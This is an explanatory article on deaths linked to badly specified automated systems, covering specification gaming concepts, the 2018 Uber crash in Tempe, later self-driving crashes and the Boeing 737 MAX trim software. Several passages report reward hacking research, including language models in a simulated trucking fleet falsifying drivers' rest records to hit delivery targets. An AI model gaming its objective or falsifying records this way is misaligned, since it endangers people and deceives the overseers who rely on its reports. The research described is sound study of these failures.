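# Deaths caused by AI systems pursuing badly specified tasks

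## How a task description can leave out human life

An automated system can kill someone by carrying out its task as described if its designers left something important out of the description. This can happen even when nothing breaks down and nobody means harm. The cases people cite include a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 and chatbots whose training rewarded users' approval. Two older cases, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX, involved no machine learning. How far the task description is to blame varies a lot from case to case.

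A specification is everything that defines what a system should do: its goal, the reward or score used to train it, the labels on its training data, its rules and its limits. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the word more narrowly, for the job of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers want it to do. It mostly discusses the objective function, the formula that training maximizes or minimizes. The broader sense suits accidents better, because a missing speed limit can cause deaths just as a badly chosen formula can. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also uses the word broadly and counts the training environment as part of the specification.

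Misspecification is a gap between the task as specified and what the designers wanted. Some gap is hard to avoid because designers can rarely measure what they want and instead specify a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Amazon, for example, built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, using resemblance to past hires as a proxy for being a strong candidate. Rudner and Toner recount that the tool copied the gender imbalance of past hiring and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". It is unclear how far Amazon ever relied on the tool.

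A bad specification is different from a malfunction, which is a failure to do what the specification says, as when a delivery robot's brakes fail. If the robot drives at full speed past a school gate because nobody wrote a rule about school gates, it has not malfunctioned, and a mechanic would find nothing wrong with it. In misuse, the harm comes from a person's purpose, as when someone steers the robot into a crowd. One accident can involve more than one of these causes, since a broken sensor does the most damage in a system whose rules let it act on that sensor alone.

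Rudner and Toner also mention designers who are indifferent to the harm, a case that the term "misspecification" doesn't fit well. If a company knows that its scoring trades lives for speed and accepts this, then the specification matches what the designers wanted and there is no misspecification, however many people die. Calling a task misspecified therefore always implies a claim about what somebody wanted, which outsiders usually have to infer from design documents and testimony.

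### What designers want, what they write, what the system does

Rudner and Toner explain three levels of specification using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, which is to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds into the robot, perhaps a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves once it is deployed.

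Misspecification is the gap between the ideal and the design, but a system's behaviour can also differ from its design. DeepMind (2022) described goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's skills carry over to new situations but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even when the specification used in training was correct. Whether to call it a malfunction is partly a matter of judgement. No component has broken, and anyone who counts the training environment as part of the specification could blame the environment for never separating the right goal from the wrong one.

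An agent can also behave well when its task is badly specified. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a set of small grid-based safety tests, one of which checks whether an agent will let an operator switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as that test allows. Its written reasoning showed that it did so because it misidentified the switch-off square as an item to collect and walked straight into it.

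Designers tend to catch crude gaps in a task description before release. Rudner and Toner worry about gaps whose effects are slow or subtle, and become apparent only over long periods or when a system operates at large scale. A gap that causes only rare deaths can go unnoticed for the same reason.

### The vase, the bleach and the closed eyes

Machine learning took much of its vocabulary for these problems from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to discuss accidents without speculating about superintelligence, so their running example is a robot that cleans an office. An accident, in their definition, is a situation in which a designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results". They then ask where things went wrong. The designer may have written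 the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it too expensive to check often, or may have written the right one and trained the system on poor data. (Later schemes for classifying accidents divide them differently.)

The wrong objective matters most here, and the paper illustrates it with a robot that must move a box across a room. Suppose a vase stands in the way and the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box. The robot will probably knock over the vase, though nobody told it to, because the objective covers only one part of the room and may "implicitly express indifference" about everything else. Two plans that move the box equally well get the same score whether or not the vase survives, and a slightly faster plan scores higher no matter what it breaks.

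Adding a penalty for breaking the vase would not prevent other kinds of damage. Amodei and colleagues mention shorting out an electrical socket and damaging the walls, and they doubt that a designer could list every such disruption in advance. The designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody knows how to write common sense as a formula. Most technical remedies for side effects are attempts to get around this problem.

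A side effect of a task is a consequence that the task's specification gives no weight. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines a negative side effect by its outcome, as anything unwanted that an agent causes in addition to the intended result once it is operating in the open world. This definition excludes system failures and deliberate attacks.

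They also argue that a side effect doesn't always mean the objective is bad. Their example is a self-driving car in Boston that was programmed not to hit obstacles and stopped for seagulls that would not move. The objective was good, but the car lacked the knowledge that it could edge forward and startle the birds, which its developers later added. Likewise, a system can kill because its score gives no weight to a person or because its model of the world does not represent the person properly, and these faults need different repairs.

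Saisubramanian and colleagues rank side effects from mild to safety-critical. They conjecture that many fall in between, such as a car splashing pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles. They write that designers generally test carefully for catastrophic side effects before deployment, but this is an assumption that can be checked against the record of actual deaths.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the specified measure in a way that defeats its purpose. A side effect does damage while the task still gets done, whereas a reward hack typically leaves the task undone. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designer rewards bleach use because clean offices tend to use a lot of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Real systems have done similar things in the laboratory. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was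 supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but flipped the red block upside down because it was rewarded for the height of that block's bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task, not the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one would have missed.

Amodei and colleagues argue that bad objectives cannot all be blamed on careless designers, because the same general causes (goals the system can observe only partly, proxies that stop tracking the goal when optimized hard) keep producing them in unrelated projects. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines reward hacking strictly, as raising the proxy while lowering the true objective, and cites a proof that gives their argument some support. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy is open to reward hacking. Except in trivial cases, where one of the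 two measures is constant or both rank all behaviours alike, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy and lower the true objective. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also treats a user's prompt as a proxy, because requirements the user never stated do not reach the system.

Current evidence from language models fits this. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area. All four models they tried preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini collected about 28 points on the visible score but 13 on a hidden score that also measured safety. When the researchers trained smaller models directly on the visible score, that score rose while the hidden one failed to improve or got worse. These results need a qualification, because the prompts never told the models what the task was. In a different test, a boat race, the researchers told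 one model to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The instruction helped a lot, but the model still fell short of the 48 that another model reached without it.

### A delivery robot scored on time

Suppose a company scores a delivery robot on time alone, and two routes lead to the same door.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per trip | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of killing someone on a trip | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
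| Expected deaths in a million trips | 100 | 0.1 |

The robot takes route A every time. Over a million trips, this saves two million minutes, a little under four years, but causes about 100 deaths, compared with an expected 0.1 on route B. The robot has not malfunctioned, and better information about the danger would not change its choice, because its score does not account for danger.

If one death counts as *w* minutes, adding the term for deaths makes a trip's score its time in minutes plus *w* times the chance of a death, where lower is better. Route A's score is 10 + *w*/10,000 and route B's is 12 + *w*/10,000,000. Route B has the lower score when *w* × (0.0001 − 0.0000001) exceeds 2, which happens once *w* passes 20,020 minutes, or about two weeks.

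The designer does not have to settle what a life is worth to get this choice right, because any serious estimate will be far above two weeks of delivery time. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of US Department of Transportation (USDOT) slides for grant applicants, values an hour of a traveller's time at $21.80 and a prevented death at $13.7 million. (Those figures are in 2024 prices; USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million in 2025 prices.) By the slides' figures, preventing a death is worth about 38 million minutes of travel time, some 1,900 times the robot's threshold. If a minute of delivery time is worth as much as a minute of travel, route A saves 73 cents a trip and adds about $1,370 in expected loss of life.

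The slides contain a made-up case with a similar structure. A $50 million project would separate a road from a railway line at a crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. If the analysis counts only the time saved, ten years of benefits come to roughly $2.3 million after discounting, against a discounted cost of about $41 million. Including the deaths raises the benefits to about $57 million. A planner who forgot to include them could do the arithmetic correctly and would still leave the crossing as it is.

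A time score could in principle pick up deaths indirectly, because a fatal collision also delays the delivery. But by the same calculation as before, the collision would have to delay the robot by two weeks before route B scored better. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because there is about a 90% chance that a thousand trial runs on route A would pass without a death.

The example assumes that both probabilities are known. On a real street, the robot would have to estimate them, and a heavy weight on deaths would not protect a person the robot failed to recognise. A written rule is not always enough either. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated trucking fleet with a target of 98% on-time delivery. Some of the models falsified drivers' rest records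 to meet the target, although their instructions required them to follow safety regulations.

### Four grades of evidence

Nobody has died on route A. The support for claiming that a system's task description helped cause real deaths varies widely, and four grades are enough to distinguish the cases.

The strongest evidence that a badly specified task contributed to a death is a finding by an official investigation, because investigators can often obtain the system's logs, examine the wreckage and question the engineers. They also tend to name several causes, so such a finding does not mean that the specification alone would have killed anyone.

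A study can show that a system errs in a way that puts lives at risk, for example by giving sick people too low a priority for care. The evidence is usually statistical, so it may support an estimate of the harm without identifying any individual who died as a result.

Other claims have only been alleged in a lawsuit or the press. A complaint gives one side's account, and if the parties settle, a court may never rule on what caused the death. Even when an allegation comes with extensive records, such as complete chat logs, the cause of death is still only alleged.

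The remaining cases are hypothetical. They include thought experiments, like the delivery robot, and simulations, like the trucking fleet, where the software actually behaved as described but the drivers were simulated. A simulation can show that a given system will take the lethal option under given conditions, but not that any system has done so outside the simulation.

The grade applies only to the claim that the system's specification contributed to the death. An inquest can establish beyond doubt that a person died, and how, while the specification's role remains an allegation.

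## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

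The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (HAR-19/03, 2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs. Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the software reported no sensor or system failure. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but for about four of those seconds the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

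### From first detection to impact

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the car was in the right-hand lane. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median and 350 feet (107 m) ahead of the car. The later classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
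|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
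| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; warning sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had already begun to slow, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The logs do not show whether the car began the slowdown it planned in the last 0.2 seconds before impact.

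### How the software lost track of her

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. For instance, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Three rules made this method fail for Herzberg.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history and treated it as new. It changed Herzberg's class at least five times, and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Each change erased the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Even when a classification held briefly, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software used the short tracking history and the assumed goal of a vehicle or bicycle to predict that she would travel along the left lane.

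The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated their current position as fixed and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. When Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of her. This would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking in that direction.

Finally, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This rule might not have been fatal by itself. If the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and without her tracking history, it could not work out where she was going from her past movement.

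The misclassification looks more like a malfunction than a misspecification, since the software was supposed to recognise pedestrians and failed to. The NTSB calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system and argues that Uber should have planned for errors. The rule about discarding history instead made path prediction worst when classification was least certain. It also made correct labels matter more than they needed to, since a car can avoid hitting something without classifying it as a bicycle or a person, as long as it can predict where it is heading.

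Uber knew that people crossed roads outside marked crossings. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and its training course included motorised dummies that moved into the car's path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in a day along this stretch of road, although an event nearby may have inflated the number. At the time of the crash, the median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and signs telling people not to cross.

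### Whether the car could have stopped

The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², or about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.7 g), and its braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Limiting this rate of change, called jerk, makes the ride smoother.

Suppose the car starts braking at 44 mph (19.7 m/s), with no delay and on a road with enough grip. Its braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, during which the car travels about 25 m and slows to 14.8 m/s. Constant braking at 7 m/s² then stops it in another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 m, for a total of about 41 m.

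When the car first detected Herzberg, it had 107 m, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. The software first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 m from the point of impact, based on its logged speeds. If the software had recognised then that she was walking into its lane, it could have stopped the car eight or nine metres short of her without exceeding its limits. By the same calculation, the last chance to stop in time within those limits came about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency a second later, with 22 m left.

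Sensor range and braking power therefore cannot explain the failure to stop. The car had enough distance to stop, but its rules for predicting the pedestrian's path delayed braking until it was too close.

### The second of suppressed braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began.

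According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Uber's reason was that it feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. This fear was reasonable, since a sudden stop on a clear road can cause a rear-end crash.

This trade-off is hard because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency arises once in 10,000 trips and the software raises a false alarm once in 10 trips, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even if braking for a real emergency prevents 500 times as much harm as a needless stop causes, a car that brakes at every alarm does about twice as much harm as good. Waiting to see whether an alarm persists filters out many false alarms but delays braking in real emergencies. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of its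 last 22 metres before the impact during the one-second wait.

The next rule is harder to defend. If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently. False alarms were a weaker reason for restraint by then, because the software had already had a second to check the hazard. The specification also gave no weight to one side effect, how badly the car hurt a person it was going to hit, so it treated hitting someone at 39 mph as no worse than hitting them at 20.

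The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing the car's response "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objects to combining this suppression with the ban on braking to soften a crash, and found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

To indicate how much these rules affected the outcome, the table gives rough impact speeds if the car had braked as soon as the software recognised the emergency, when it was travelling at 43 mph and was 22 m away. It assumes that the car would have hit Herzberg at the same point on the road.

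| Braking rule | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, but no delay | about 35 mph |
| Same maximum braking, with a looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g, after a lag of 0.2 seconds | about 14 mph |

The 0.92 g in the last row is the average deceleration that Tempe police found the car capable of on that road. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because under the jerk limit the brakes would still have had too little time to build up force. Removing both restrictions could have made the collision much less violent. But the larger failure came earlier, when the car still had room to avoid the collision.

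### The safeguards that were missing

Volvo had built emergency braking that could detect pedestrians into the car, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to deal with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with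 the same model at the same speed. The car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The operator was another safeguard, and Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone instead. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about a second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

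Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. Uber said this let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection. A second person might have spotted the hazard or discouraged the operator from watching television.

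Supervisors could have caught the phone use, since every car had a camera facing the operator. But they rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety.

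Uber's earlier record also gave little indication of how its software would handle a person crossing in the dark. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Across all its test locations, Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

### What NTSB named as the cause

The NTSB judged that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing away from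 a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB did not mention tracking history or suppressed braking in its statement of probable cause. It addressed them in separate findings, where it faulted Uber for not managing the software's known limitations and concluded that the braking design increased the risks of testing. The evidence about how the software behaved is therefore as strong as evidence of this kind gets, but there is weaker official support for calling the software's specification a cause of death. Still, the stopping distances are good evidence that different rules would have saved Herzberg.

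An attentive operator would probably have saved her too, and so would Volvo's automatic braking system. All of these causes were necessary for the crash. The operator's inattention only partly excuses the software, because Uber had designed the emergency rules around a person who would react within a second or so, without an alert, after hours of watching a car that usually drove itself. The NTSB concluded from the research that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

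Whether this was misspecification depends on what counts as the system. The software's task description had a clear gap, because the car had to drive on city streets but the software did not allow for people crossing between junctions. Uber might have replied that the system under test included the operator, who was responsible for watching for jaywalkers. On that view, the braking rules did what Uber wanted, and the mistake was in the specification's underlying assumptions about the operator, which reading the code would not have revealed.

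### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the company had changed nearly every rule described above. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking, and it could brake hard to make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

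Uber then replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a newer version of the software. It reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Engineers who know the details of a crash can be expected to change the software to prevent it, so this result is modest evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian. It does show that the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her as a pedestrian.

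Uber also reported that ending the suppression had not led to more false alarms. This suggests that the original delay may have been longer than it needed to be, but the comparison is imperfect because the car was now driving at up to 25 mph instead of 45, and other parts of the software had also improved.

Uber again put two people in each car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate them. NTSB also asked Arizona to review applications for such tests. As of NTSB's report, Arizona had not changed its requirements, so another developer could still have tested there as Uber had.

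### Later crashes

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 came closer to being a case of a badly specified rule. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice to NHTSA, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her forward. She travelled about 20 feet under the car and was seriously injured. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the rule was dangerous when the software had not detected that someone was under the car. Cruise's own account establishes that the software contributed to her injuries, and the event counts as a near miss because she survived.

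The evidence about Comma, which sells a driver-assistance device that owners add to ordinary cars, is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the crashes killed three people and injured 11 others. The device was powered on or engaged in all five, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. NHTSA suspects that the device may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

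These crashes may resemble the one in Tempe. Comma says its software limits its own braking by design, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Nobody has established that this limit mattered in any of the crashes. At least one of the fatal crashes may have involved software that someone other than Comma had modified, in which case Comma's specification may not be the relevant one. Comma also tells drivers that they must be ready to take over at all times.

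A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows why the logs matter. A Tesla left the road and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, and the driver told police that the car had been driving itself. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary statement, confirms that he had engaged Tesla's "Full Self Driving (Supervised)" system. But the car's data indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that the speed limit on the street was 30 mph. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter.

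NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Katy crash. The evidence so far suggests that the driving software did not cause it, and the case does not belong among deaths from a badly specified task. It is one of 46 special investigations that NHTSA has opened in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance technology, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). More than a dozen of those crashes killed someone. The count includes any crash that NHTSA chose to examine, regardless of what the software did.

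### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

These cases don't show how often driverless cars crash. The most extensive figures come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities and compares their crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than they estimated human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90%.

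Waymo produced both the mileage data and the comparison, and the estimates for human drivers depend on corrections for crashes not reported to the police, but the differences are too large for those corrections to easily explain. The results apply to Waymo's cars, not to Uber's 2018 prototype or to driver-assistance systems like Tesla's and Comma's, which need a person to supervise them.

The figures for deaths are much less certain. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. A low average can also hide a rule that is lethal in rare circumstances, as Cruise's rule about pulling over nearly was.

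## The Boeing 737 MAX and its automatic trim system, 2018–2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional, rule-based flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. It is relevant here because it did its narrow task as designed, and 346 people died in two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157.

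In both crashes, a sensor sent MCAS a false reading, and the software responded as Boeing had specified. The evidence that this specification contributed to the deaths is stronger than in the Uber case, because Indonesia's official investigation lists the design of MCAS as a contributing factor.

### What MCAS was for

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The MAX had bigger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator that certified the plane, these changes made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in a few unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall (FAA, 2020).

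MCAS made the column feel heavier again. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Boeing also had a commercial reason for MCAS, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash. The company wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots moving between them would need no simulator training.

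The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS read only one on each flight. It used that sensor's reading as a proxy for the true angle and had no way to detect when the reading was wrong.

Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabilizer 0.6° at a time. In March 2016, after flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5° at low speeds. KNKT puts the stabilizer's full nose-down travel at 4.2°, so two uncorrected activations could now use all of it, compared with seven under the original limit.

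Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. Repeated activation makes sense when the angle really is too high, but a faulty sensor could keep it going indefinitely. If each activation moved the stabilizer 2.5° and the pilots reversed only 2°, half a degree would remain each time, and the fifth activation would reach the 4.2° limit.

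On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any electric command that was trimming the nose down. MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### The two flights

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic replaced the plane's left sensor with a refurbished one that read about 21° too high. A repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it. On the next flight MCAS activated 12 times. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, took three minutes and 40 seconds to find a solution, which was to disconnect the stabilizer's electric trim with two cutout switches. They then flew on to Jakarta. The captain's log entry did not mention that the crew had used the switches, or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, had been running for the whole flight.

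A different crew flew the plane the next morning. The stick shaker started at liftoff, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming this took. The first officer trimmed too little. By the end, the pull on the column exceeded 100 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the crew could not hold the nose up.

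Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing pilots to respond to such an event with the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes using the cutout switches. The FAA reasoned from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no warning could handle the failure. MCAS stayed the same, so the pilots remained the main safeguard.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after liftoff, 59° above the right one. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) uses preliminary data to reconstruct what happened next. The captain reversed only part of the first nose-down movement. After a second one, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the directive required. But the stabilizer was still out of position, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim,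 so they could only move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the plane dived.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Aircraft makers begin a safety assessment with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could fail and assign each failure to one of four classes of severity. The class determines how rare the failure has to be.

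| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries and some deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion |

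Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That rating allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. It also did not require Boeing to trace which component faults could cause such an activation, although the two higher ratings would have. KNKT believes that this analysis could have identified the single sensor as a weak point.

The rating was based on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, could hold the nose up with the column alone, and, if the movement continued, would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

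Boeing tested these expectations in a flight simulator in 2012. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, and the pilots recovered by pulling back on the column. But the engineers did not simulate repeated activations or a failed sensor, which would have set off the stick shaker and made the instruments disagree.

The sources conflict over what happened after Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. According to the NTSB, Boeing's documents indicate that pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator and left the rating unchanged. KNKT found that no simulator test had let MCAS move the stabilizer by the full 2.5°. Both agencies agree that Boeing never tested the combination of alerts that the crews faced.

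According to Boeing slides from December 2018, engineers discussed repeated activation with test pilots in June 2016 and judged it "no worse" than a single activation, reasoning that pilots would retrim the aircraft each time. The Seattle Times reporter Dominic Gates writes in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* that the formal certification papers did not include this discussion.

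The sensors were reliable enough for a failure that Boeing had classed as a major hazard. KNKT cites 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is about a hundred times rarer than the limit for a major hazard but a hundred times more frequent than the limit for a catastrophic one. Boeing misjudged how severe the failure would be, and better statistics on the sensor would not have revealed that mistake.

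### The discount for rare manoeuvres

Boeing's assessment rated an unintended activation during an extreme banked turn at high speed as "hazardous", which would normally have called for a second sensor. Boeing avoided that by multiplying two probabilities. It put the chance of a MAX being in such a turn at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of the malfunction at less than 1 in 100,000. The product is less than 1 in 100 million, which is within the limit for a hazardous failure.

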